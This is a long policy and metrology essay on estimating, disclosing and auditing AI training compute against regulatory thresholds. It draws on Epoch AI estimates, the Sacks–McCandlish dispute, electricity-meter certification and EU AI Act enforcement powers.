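Erben and colleagues describe how the forecast becomes more reliable as training approaches, though they don't give percentages. Three to twelve months before training, a company knows roughly how many parameters the model will have and how much compute will be available. One to three months before, it has a design and a preliminary training plan. Two to six weeks before, it tests the design on smaller models and measures how efficiently they run. In the last days or weeks, it commits the chips and fixes the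 configuration. They think this last stage is the best time to notify, because the estimate is then fairly reliable and the company hasn't yet used most of the compute.

Even at that stage, the uncertainty can exceed 30%. Before the same run of 8,192 chips starts, for example, the company plans for 35 days but thinks the run could take from 28 to 49, since delays are more likely than an early finish. Trial runs suggest utilisation between 35% and 45%, and the number of working chips should be within 5% of the plan.

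For a lopsided range like this, JCGM suggests moving the estimate to the midpoint, which is 38.5 days. The standard uncertainty is the full width divided by √12, or 6.1 days, which is 16% of the midpoint. Utilisation contributes 7.2% and the number of chips 2.9%. The combined standard uncertainty is 17.6%, and the expanded uncertainty is twice that, or 35%. Running time accounts for 80% of the variance, whereas utilisation was the largest contributor in the regulator's uncertainty budget.

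Moving from 35 days to the midpoint of 38.5 also raises the forecast from 9.8 × 10^24 to 1.08 × 10^25, so the company notifies when it otherwise wouldn't. The chance of exceeding the threshold is about 65%, which most people would call reasonably likely. A provider that forecasts from its schedule should therefore use the average of the plausible outcomes rather than the date it hopes to meet.

This budget treats running time and utilisation as independent, which is right if the company will train for as long as it has the chips and can't predict exactly how long that will be. Many companies instead decide in advance how many tokens to train on. If the chips run more slowly than expected, training takes longer and total compute stays the same. The errors in running time and utilisation cancel, and the company can forecast compute much better from the model's structure and the planned number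 of tokens. Hardware failures also matter little in this case, because they mostly delay the run. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced MFU by only about 1% in Llama 3's training.

Post-training is harder to predict. Suppose the planned number of tokens gives exactly 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, and the company expects reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to add between 5% and 25%. The total will then be between 1.03 and 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold in every case, so the company should notify before pre-training starts. If it hasn't decided how much post-training to do, 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP is only a lower limit on the total.

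Erben and colleagues recommend updating the notification when training is complete and again when the model is final. They note that some developers may move to continuous training, where compute accumulates without a clear start or end. In that case, they suggest that a provider notify when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. The length of that period would then matter as much as the accuracy of the forecast. The model in the earlier example, which crosses the threshold in its seventh month of updates, would require notification at the outset if the period were a year, but not if it were six months.

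## How well can outsiders estimate an undisclosed figure?

A regulator that knows the number of chips and the dates of a training run can get within about 60% of the right total, even if it has to guess the utilisation. Outside researchers often know neither the chip count nor the dates. For most leading models of the past year, developers have published too little information to apply either formula. Epoch AI estimates training compute for some models from very little evidence, and the top of its widest error range is almost a thousand times the bottom.

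### How Epoch AI fills the gaps

When a developer reports a total, Epoch AI records it. Otherwise, Epoch applies one of the two formulas to whatever the developer has disclosed and makes assumptions about the rest. OpenAI said that training its 2020 image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, but didn't give the number format or utilisation. Epoch assumed FP16, because a large company trained the model in 2020, and a utilisation of 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A utilisation of 50%, the top of Epoch's usual range, would give 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. If only the cost of a run is known, Epoch can use it to estimate the chip time, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a page that republishes Epoch's database.

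When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch can estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce the model's scores, and combines the result with anything known about the developer's hardware.

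This method assumes that the undisclosed model turned compute into ability about as efficiently as the reference models did. A developer with better algorithms will get higher scores from the same compute, so the method will overestimate how much compute it used. If algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, reference models two years older than the target would make the estimate about six times too high. Epoch tries to limit this error by choosing reference models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

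Epoch gives each model one of three confidence grades, each corresponding to a 90% interval. The last two columns of the table apply these grades to a model with a central estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale.

| Grade | Typical evidence | Error either way | 90% interval (FLOP) | Chance of being above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Chips and training time from a technical paper | 3 times | 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 | 4% |
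| Likely | A detailed leak, or the size of a data centre | 10 times | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 | 20% |
| Speculative | Compute of models with similar abilities | 31 times | 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 | 28% |

Even Epoch's best grade allows a much larger error than the EU's 30% margin. Epoch gives an estimate this grade when the only missing input is a language model's utilisation, since 30–50% is a fairly narrow range. An unknown number format can be enough to lower the grade. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it on one V100 for a week but didn't say which format they used, and the choice of format alone could change the total fourfold. GPT-4 is Epoch's example of a Speculative estimate, because the training time and hardware come from second-hand reports.

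The grade describes whichever is least certain among a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model whose compute is well known can therefore have a poor grade because its dataset size is uncertain.

### The models with no estimate

In a December 2026 article for Our World in Data, *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler called on AI companies to publish their training compute. They warned that Epoch's indirect estimates can be off "by a factor of 30 or more". In her own summary, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), Ritchie instead wrote "as much as a factor of 30". The article's wording is more accurate because the factor of 30 comes from a 90% interval, which leaves one true value in ten outside it. But errors that large should be expected only for Speculative estimates, and many of the others are much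 more accurate.

The missing models are a bigger problem. Ritchie reports that half of the models in the dataset have no estimate, and that most of these are frontier models, including almost every leading model of the past year. No developer has directly reported a total for any model on her timeline of leading models. A trend fitted to the dataset therefore relies mostly on older models and on models from developers who publish their methods, such as DeepSeek.

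### DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. Using 6PD, the parameter and token counts give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts the MFU at 39% if half of the attention term counts and 44% if all of it does, both measured against the BF16 peak. Combined with the GPU-hours and that peak, these percentages give 3.7 and 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Later training stages added less than 5% to the GPU-hours.

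An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 30–50% utilisation would estimate 2.8–4.7 × 10^24 FLOP with the BF16 peak, or 5.7–9.5 × 10^24 FLOP with the FP8 peak. The choice of peak affects the result more than the assumed utilisation does, but all the estimates are below the EU's threshold.

Anthropic has published none of these inputs for its Claude Opus models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, explains how he guessed them in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He started with the price Anthropic charges to run the model, assumed a profit margin, and used these to estimate a cost per token, which depends on the number of active parameters and how efficiently the chips run. For the training data, he assumed a fixed number of tokens per active parameter, based on the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of compute.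 He has since revised his guess for the Opus 4 series, and the table shows both versions next to DeepSeek-V3.

| Input | DeepSeek-V3 (published) | Opus 4 series (first guess) | Opus 4 series (revised guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 400 | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
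| Number format | Mostly FP8 | FP8 | BF16 |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | About 50,000 H100s | About 25,000 H100s |
| **6PD (FLOP)** | **3.3 × 10^24** | **3.0 × 10^26** | **7.3 × 10^25** |

The first guess is three times California's threshold, and the revised one is below it. Both are plausible as hardware estimates. At 40% utilisation, either training run would take a little under three months, because the revised guess also assumes half as many chips, each with half the peak rate.

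An error in the number of parameters counts twice in this method. If D is r tokens per parameter, then D = rP and the formula becomes

C ≈ 6rP²

Lowering P from 650 to 450 billion cuts the total by about half, and halving r halves it again. The ratio r is hard to guess. If Nesov had known V3's active parameters exactly and applied his ratios of 60 and 120, his total would have been three to seven times too low, because DeepSeek used 400 tokens per parameter. The comparison is a little unfair, since he chose the ratios for a model that activates a larger share of its parameters. But with 400 tokens per parameter, the revised guess for Opus would rise to 4.9 × 10^26.

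Nesov revised his guess because Anthropic had just disclosed something about its totals, so the new figure isn't independent evidence for what Anthropic said.

### Sacks and McCandlish

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, began arguing in October against a federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He says Anthropic wrote the bill. In a post on X reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" and predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, but it doesn't quote him on the figure or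 give a basis for it.

On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises his statement. McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some capable models. Anthropic had supported that figure in California as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though he doesn't have their figures.

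The two statements can both be true. McCandlish wrote about "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could be well above 10^26. Sacks was talking about leading models in general, and other companies may use far more compute than Anthropic. The policy question depends on which models are the exceptions. If California's definition gives the same totals as McCandlish's, most of this year's Claude models weren't frontier models under state law, and Anthropic didn't have to publish transparency reports for them.

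Outside estimates can't settle the matter. The two figures differ by a factor of ten, and both would fall well inside the interval of a Speculative estimate of 3 × 10^26. Estimating compute from benchmark scores would be especially misleading if McCandlish is right that recent progress came largely from better algorithms, because those gains would be counted as extra compute.

Estimates of a company's total stock of chips don't establish how much compute a single training run used either, because they cover research, training and serving customers together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes such estimates for five leading developers, including Anthropic, based on power capacity, financial filings, analysts' figures and studies of data centres. If a company ran the equivalent of a million H100s at 40% of their BF16 peak for 90 days, they would perform 3.1 × 10^27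 operations. A training run that used a thirtieth of the chips would reach about 10^26, and one that used a third would reach about 10^27. An outsider would need to know how the company divided its chips to tell which figure was right. Anthropic has started to release some information of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measures that Anthropic wants the public to see.

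To settle the dispute, Anthropic would have to name the models and give a total for each, and Sacks would have to say which models he meant and where his figure came from. If he meant other companies' models, those companies would have to publish totals too. All of them would also have to explain how they counted. According to backslashN, McCandlish later said on X that his figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. That removes one large ambiguity, but he did not explain further what he counted.

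Compute totals for the same project can differ several-fold depending on how the definition treats parent models. A useful disclosure would therefore state whether its total includes parent models, private synthetic data, the generation of answers in reinforcement learning, and the base model's original training when a new version builds on old weights. It should also give the uncertainty, at least for any model whose total is close to 10^26.

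### Secrecy and the case for publishing

Developers mainly fear that disclosure will help their competitors. McCandlish accepted that even his limited statement would do so, but thought the issue had become too important for continued secrecy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar judgement in November when he published the company's pre-training loss over time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the data gives rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic then released its own loss curve, and its chief science officer remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that laboratories "rarely share this kind of data".

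A compute total would probably reveal more than a loss curve about how efficient a company's training methods are, because rivals can already test its model and could compare the results with the compute used. A rival that had used five times as much compute for a similar model would learn how much it could gain by improving its algorithms, but not much about how to improve them. The same 7 × 10^25 FLOP could come from training a model with 450 billion active parameters on 27 trillion tokens or one with 300 billion on 40 trillion, although a rival could narrow this down by guessing the model's size from its price, as Nesov did.

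The case for publication depends on the same comparison between compute and ability. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler want to know how much of AI's recent progress came from more compute and how much from better methods. More compute requires chip factories, power stations and grid connections, which take years to build. Better methods have no such physical limits, so if they account for most of the progress, governments may have much less time to react. *Please Report Your Compute* made a similar argument to researchers some years earlier, and added that reported figures would give regulators a concrete basis for rules.

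Outside estimates are a poor substitute for disclosed figures when studying how compute relates to ability. When Epoch infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, it already assumes a particular relationship between the two, and it tells users to exclude such estimates from any study of that relationship. The models that would be most informative are also the most likely to have no other estimate.

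One objection to tracking compute comes from a researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, who prefers to track loss because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. This is a good reason not to use compute alone as a measure of progress. But calculating efficiency requires knowing the compute, so the objection also supports publishing the totals.

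Ritchie argues that companies could release the figures the same day, because they already have to know them for regulators. This is largely right for models covered by the EU's notification rules. But a reader replied to Ritchie that companies count FLOP in different ways, and the disagreements over synthetic data and parent models support this. To make the figures comparable, each company would have to publish its counting rules with its total, or all companies would have to adopt the same rules.

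Companies could also publish totals rounded to the nearest half order of magnitude (10^25, 3 × 10^25, 10^26 and so on). This would introduce an error of at most a factor of about 1.8. That is too coarse to classify a model near a legal threshold, but it is more precise than Epoch's best grade and would hide small differences between competitors. It would also have been enough to tell whether this year's leading models were closer to 10^26 or 10^27.

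## How does metrology make a measurement trustworthy to others?

If AI companies published their training compute, readers would still have to take the totals on trust. Electricity customers are in a similar position, because few of them can measure the energy they use. Most accept the bill anyway, because the supplier didn't certify its own meter and an independent laboratory can test it if there is a dispute. These methods come from metrology, the science of measurement. Many of them could also be applied to training compute, although no government appears to certify compute counters yet.

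### Calibration, traceability and accreditation

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), published by JCGM, the committee that wrote the rules on uncertainty, defines calibration in two steps. A laboratory first compares known values with what the instrument shows for them, then uses that comparison to turn later readings into results. If it passes 10.00 kWh through a meter and the display shows 10.08, the meter reads 0.8% high, so a later reading of 310 kWh means about 307.5 kWh. Calibration does not change the meter. Changing its settings to remove the 0.8% error is called adjustment, and the laboratory then has to calibrate the meter again.

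The laboratory knows that it passed 10.00 kWh only because somebody calibrated its equipment. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability* defines a result as traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference. Each calibration adds some uncertainty. For a household meter, the chain might run from the meter to a test bench, then to the laboratory's best reference meter, and then to a national measurement institute. If these three comparisons have standard uncertainties of 0.08%, 0.03% and 0.01%, the combined uncertainty is 0.086%, nearly all of it from the comparison with the test bench.

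JCGM warns that traceability doesn't guarantee a small enough uncertainty or rule out mistakes. It adds that when a result depends on several inputs, each input should be traceable, and the effort spent on tracing it should match its contribution to the result. A regulator using the hardware-based formula with rough data should therefore concentrate on utilisation, which accounted for 92% of the variance in the earlier uncertainty budget.

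Customers also need a reason to believe the laboratory. Accreditation bodies assess laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory has to show that its staff are competent and impartial, that its methods work, that its equipment has traceable calibrations and that it evaluates uncertainty properly. It also has to compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can, for example by measuring the same instrument in turn. IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022), a glossary from an American accreditation body, ties accreditation to a defined scope. A laboratory accredited for electricity meters has therefore not shown that it can test the counters on an AI chip, and nobody could accredit it for that until an agreed test method existed.

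### An electricity meter from design to dispute

Manufacturers that sell household electricity meters in the EU must comply with the Measuring Instruments Directive (*Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014). The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which writes model rules for national laws, covers the tests for these meters in more detail in R 46, *Active electrical energy meters* (2012).

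The process starts with type approval, in which an outside body examines a design before the manufacturer sells any meters based on it. The manufacturer submits documents describing how the meter measures, where its seals are, which software modules affect the result and which commands the meter accepts. A laboratory then tests samples. SIQ, which certifies meters under the directive, describes two routes in *Electrical energy meters new developments and changes*. It can examine the type and then check the quality system for production, or it can combine a design examination with full quality assurance.

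The manufacturer also chooses an accuracy class, which sets the maximum permissible error. For normal loads and reference conditions, OIML allows ±2% in class A, ±1% in class B, ±0.5% in class C and ±0.2% in class D. It recommends at least class B for customers who use more than 5,000 kWh a year, because the same percentage error costs them more.

Temperature, voltage and other influence quantities can shift a reading even though they aren't what is being measured. The laboratory varies them one at a time and checks how much the error changes. For a class B meter at normal load, changing the voltage by 10% may shift the error by at most 0.7 percentage points. The error limits for the EU's own classes, A to C, include some of these effects. For a single-phase meter at normal load, the limits for classes A, B and C are 3.5%, 2% and 0.7% between 5 and 30 °C, rising to 9%, 4% and 1.5% between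 −40 and −25 °C.

The test must be much more accurate than the meter. OIML generally requires the uncertainty of an accuracy test to be less than a fifth of the permissible error, so the limit is 0.2% for a class B meter at normal load. If a regulator applied the same rule to the 30% margin in the EU's AI guidelines, its check of a compute figure would need an uncertainty below 6%. In the earlier example, the developer with full logs met that limit with an uncertainty of 4.8%, but the regulator with rough data had an uncertainty of 60%.

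After type approval, initial verification checks the meters that come off the production line. An inspector can test every meter or, where national law allows it, a random sample from a batch of the same type and year. For a batch of 1,000, the inspector can sample 40 meters and allow no failures, sample 70 and allow one, or sample 100 and allow two. Under any of these plans, a batch with 7% bad meters has at most about a 5% chance of passing. But if only 1% of the meters are bad, the batch fails the 40-meter test about a third of the time and the 100-meter test about 7% of the time, so a manufacturer of fairly good meters benefits from the larger sample.

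The inspector then makes sure that the meter has its seals. The directive requires security measures that leave evidence of any intervention. OIML applies the same idea to software:

- The meter must identify its software version on command, and the type certificate must list that identification.
- Changing a protected setting must require breaking a seal or using secure access, such as a smart card with a log of who used it. A simple password isn't enough.
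- The meter must stop registering energy while someone changes a setting specific to that device.
- Readings that leave the meter must carry protection that shows where and when they originated and whether anyone has altered them. The secret keys stay inside the meter, behind a seal.

OIML provides two procedures to keep software updates from undermining the approval. In a verified update, an inspector tests the meter again before anyone can use it for billing. In a traced update, a permanent part of the software checks the origin and integrity of the new version and logs every attempt, including failed ones. When the log is full, the meter accepts no more updates until somebody breaks a seal.

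Repaired or altered meters go through the initial verification tests again. For other meters in service, OIML lets national authorities decide when to re-verify them, how much error to tolerate and whether a reduced test is enough.

In the earlier billing example, a meter showed 310 kWh when the household had used 304, an error of 2.0%. If the household disputes the bill, a laboratory can measure the error, inspect the seals, read the log and compare the software with the certificate. The error would just pass the EU's class B limit at room temperature, but it is twice OIML's basic limit for class B. The law specifies in advance which limit applies. The directive also makes the reading on the meter's display the basis for the price, so that reading is the number in dispute.

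The EU also forbids manufacturers to exploit the permissible error or systematically favour one party. A supplier couldn't have all its meters set to read 1.9% high, even if each was within a 2% limit. The Commission's guidelines on training compute have no such rule.

### Tighter limits for larger emitters

The EU Emissions Trading System requires power stations and factories to surrender an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Most of them calculate their emissions rather than measure the gas in the chimney. For combustion, they multiply the amount of fuel burned by its energy content and by the emissions per unit of energy. The total depends on several inputs with their own uncertainties, as does a hardware-based estimate of training compute.

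Commission Implementing Regulation 2018/2066 sets four tiers for how accurately operators must know the amount of fuel they burn in a year.

| Tier | Largest permitted uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% |
| 2 | ±5% |
| 3 | ±2.5% |
| 4 | ±1.5% |

Operators of plants that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must in principle use the highest tier for their main fuels. For smaller plants, they need only tier 2 for liquid and gaseous fuels and tier 1 for solid fuels. An operator that shows the required tier is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive can go one tier lower for a plant above 500,000 tonnes and two tiers lower for any other plant. If even tier 1 is infeasible or too expensive for part of a plant, the operator can use its own method, but the uncertainty of the plant's total emissions must stay within 7.5% for plants emitting up to 50,000 tonnes, 5% for those emitting up to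 500,000 tonnes and 2.5% for larger ones.

All these percentages refer to a 95% interval, because the regulation, unlike the Commission's AI guidelines, defines uncertainty that way.

An independent verifier accredited by a national accreditation body must also check each plant's annual report. Errors generally count as material if they exceed 5% of the plant's emissions, or 2% for plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes.

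Emissions trading has stricter accuracy tiers for large plants because every tonne costs money. An uncertainty of 1.5% at a plant that emits a million tonnes is 15,000 tonnes, whereas 5% at a plant that emits 40,000 tonnes is 2,000. With a compute threshold, accuracy matters mainly for models close to it, so tiers for training compute should depend on the distance from the threshold. Regulators might accept an uncertainty of 30% for most models and require 5% for those between, say, 7 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 operations. If a law capped total compute instead, every operation would matter, and tiers based on size would make more sense.

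### What a certified compute counter would need

A certifier would first need to define the measurand, the quantity to be measured. The rules for electric vehicle chargers show how precise that definition has to be. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires manufacturers to determine a charger's accuracy at the point where the vehicle connects, so energy lost as heat in the charging cable shouldn't appear on the driver's bill.

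For training compute, the corresponding choice is between the operations the chips execute and the operations the model requires. A chip counter can measure only the executed operations, which include recomputing activations. A regulator relying on certified counters would have to include recomputation in the legal definition or approve a method for subtracting it.

Defining a unit for compute is easy because FLOP are counted, whereas a kilowatt-hour needs a physical realisation. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft of the fourth edition that was out for a vote from April to July, treats counts as "quantities with the unit one". Its definition of traceability also allows a result to be traced to a measurement procedure. A chain of calibrations for compute could therefore end in a written counting rule, which laboratories in different countries could apply without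 exchanging physical standards.

The counter would still need calibration against reference workloads, which are programs with exactly known operation counts. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows takes 2 × 8,192³, or 1.10 × 10^12, operations by the usual convention. A million repetitions take 1.10 × 10^18 operations, which an H100 could finish in about 19 minutes at its peak BF16 rate. Supercomputer rankings use a similar method. Their LINPACK benchmark solves n equations with n unknowns and counts about ⅔n³ operations. Its rules exclude algorithms that reach the answer with fewer operations, because the formula would then overstate the work. A certifier could add a small, fully specified training run to test attention and the backward pass as well.

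Suppose the counter shows 1.13 × 10^18 for the matrix workload, which is about 2.5% too high. This error is consistent with the effect of zero-filled tiles that NVIDIA's team measured. An auditor could correct later readings for it, but only for matrices of similar shape. If a chip works in tiles of 128 rows and a matrix has 129, the chip processes 256 rows, and the counter shows almost twice the true number. Matrix shape is therefore an influence quantity for compute measurements, as temperature is for electrical measurements. Number format and sparsity are also influence quantities for compute.

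OIML's minimum verification tests for electricity meters have fairly direct equivalents:

| Test of an electricity meter | Equivalent for a compute counter |
|---|---|
| With no current, the meter registers almost nothing | When the chip is idle or only copying data, the counter shows almost no operations |
| The meter registers a very small current | The counter registers small matrices with known operation counts |
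| The error stays within limits from minimum to maximum current | The error stays within limits at several utilisations and in every number format |
| The stored total agrees with the test pulses | The total for a job agrees with the sum of its intervals |

The "GPU utilisation" that a chip's driver reports would fail the first test, since it can be near 100% while the chip does no arithmetic.

The results would determine an accuracy class. For chargers, the EU combines the basic permissible error with the permissible shifts for frequency, voltage and temperature by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If a compute counter had a basic limit of 1% and permissible shifts of 1% for number format, 2% for sparsity and 3% for matrix shape, its overall limit would be √(1 + 1 + 4 + 9), or about 3.9%. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has published the necessary tests.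 Testing one influence at a time could miss errors that appear only when influences combine, as in a sparse multiplication in FP8.

In a large cluster, testing the design matters more than testing each chip. If 8,192 counters have independent errors of 3%, the error in their average is about 0.03%. But if the design makes all of them read 2% high, the total is also 2% high. Type approval could find that error by testing a few samples. The certifier would still need to check that the other chips matched the approved type and ran the approved firmware.

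Even an accurate counter would not show which operations belong to which model. Two developers could have identical readings but different legal totals if one spent a fifth of its operations on failed experiments, which the EU excludes. An electricity meter doesn't show which appliance used the energy either, but this doesn't affect the bill because the customer pays for all of it.

### Who could certify it

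The European Union directive allows member states to require certified instruments for reasons such as public interest and public safety, so this kind of law isn't limited to trade. But the directive covers only the instruments listed in its annexes, so a compute counter would need a new annex, as chargers did.

Updating measurement law could take a long time. An amendment the European Union adopted in March 2026 says the technical requirements had stayed the same for more than 20 years while chargers and other new instruments came onto the market. Member states will apply the amendment from October 2028, and chargers that meet only existing national rules can still enter the market until April 2030. By comparison, NVIDIA went from the A100 to Rubin in about six years and changed the relative speeds of the number formats. A workable law for compute would probably fix the general requirements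 and let a standards body update the reference workloads for each new chip.

No standards body has publicly taken on that job so far. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that compute accounting lacks a generally accepted standard and compares it with financial accounting, where companies can combine records from several banks. Many existing software tools estimate compute instead of measuring it, and others work only with one supplier's products. CSET wants NIST (the US standards institute), ISO and the engineering association IEEE to write a standard with companies that already track their own compute use. These companies know which records are practical to keep, but they would be helping to write the rules for their own reports.

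China has moved further on official test methods. *两部门发文布局人工智能计量能力建设* (王, 2026) reports that the country's market regulator and planning agency issued AI metrology guidelines in May. The guidelines are meant to make AI performance measurable, comparable and traceable, partly through reference datasets and ways to monitor the internal state of AI systems. In November, the market regulator approved a national guidance document with metrics and a unified test method for clusters that train and run large models, according to 第一财经's *《智能计算集群效能指标与测试方法》指导性技术文件发布* (2026). Such a test could supply some of the reference workloads, but it doesn't add up the operations in a particular training run.

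China also monitors its national computing capacity. 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) puts the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS (2.185 × 10^21 operations per second) in June 2026, and specifies the number format, FP16, which makes the figure much more useful. At 40% utilisation, this capacity could perform 10^25 operations in a little over three hours, so even a very accurate capacity figure wouldn't show whether any one model had crossed a threshold.

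### Open telemetry as a first layer

Under a proposal published online in September 2026, publicly funded computing centres would first publish telemetry that their chips already produce, such as power, clock speed and temperature, with labels describing what the chips were doing. Researchers could use this archive to develop and compare verification methods. Later layers could add network monitoring, external power and electromagnetic sensors, and attestation by the chips. The proposal's long-term model is an international measurement body similar to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures.

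Switzerland is the suggested starting point, because researchers there trained the open model Apertus on Alps, a public cluster with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips. A public project like this has both a large cluster and labels it can share, whereas frontier companies probably wouldn't share their labels and individual researchers lack large clusters. Apertus is also a good candidate for a reference run because its weights and training data are public, so outsiders could count the operations themselves. At 40% of their BF16 peak, 10,000 of these chips would take about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP, so Alps is large enough to test counters on a run near the EU's threshold.

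The proposal's first goal is to distinguish training a model from running one and from computing unrelated to AI. Under the draft VIM, this would be an examination of a nominal property, because the result is a category. Measuring training compute requires a quantity, the number of operations, which can't be read from temperature or clock speed. To support that measurement, the centres would also have to publish readings from the chips' arithmetic counters and the exact operation count of each workload.

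The proposal draws an analogy with Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. During an outage of about a week in 2019, the public had no independent way to see what the satellites were doing. Within roughly two months, volunteers had built Galmon, a network of receivers that monitors the satellites. This was possible because the satellites broadcast to everyone and the EU publishes the signal's format. Chip telemetry stays inside the data centre unless the operator releases it, which weakens the analogy.

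The proposal acknowledges that operators could falsify the data. The operator controls the software that reports the readings, and an outsider currently can't tell a genuine record from an altered one or a copy of an earlier run. Electricity meters address this with seals and protected keys, and signed counters inside chips might do the same for compute. Participation would also be voluntary at first, so the archive would mostly describe operators that nobody was worried about. A company might also present its participation as a substitute for real verification. Even so, unfalsified data from Alps could show how much counter readings vary between chips, software versions and types of work, which a certifier would need to know before setting an accuracy class.

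## Can an auditor confirm the figure for a declared run?

Without certified counters, an auditor has to start from the developer's own records. These are enough to catch careless mistakes and very large misstatements, but not a consistent false account. To catch one, the auditor needs evidence from somebody else, such as the company that rented out the chips, or has to repeat part of the training.

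### What officials can demand

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, this documentation must include the number of operations used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A compute figure should therefore be on file even for models far below 10^25 FLOP. But free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, so a developer that says its open model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have no such documentation.

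*Article 91* (European Commission) also lets the Commission request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. That seems broad enough to cover job logs, token counts and cloud invoices. The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

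If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model, with help from any independent experts the Commission appoints. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says the Commission can request access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to the level that the provider's own employees have.

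The regulation doesn't mention the cluster that trained the model or the cluster's logs. Its list is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that employee-level access includes both. A provider could reply that Article 92 covers access to the model, which doesn't include the cluster. Neither article mentions entering a data centre, whereas EU competition officials can search business premises.

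The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A developer therefore has good reason to keep its training logs for at least that long.

California's SB 53 doesn't require a compute figure and has no counterpart to Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act. A dispute over whether a model had passed 10^26 operations would probably go to the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law in court and could seek the records there.

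### Enforcement since August 2026

Days before the EU's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first requests for information to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

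None of these accounts mentions a check on a compute figure. The closest is a remark by Mätzler, who represents providers, that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, but these were about safety incidents and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter published that month by three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. They also urge the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, which suggests it had not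 yet taken these steps.

In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check self-reported figures.

### The concordance test

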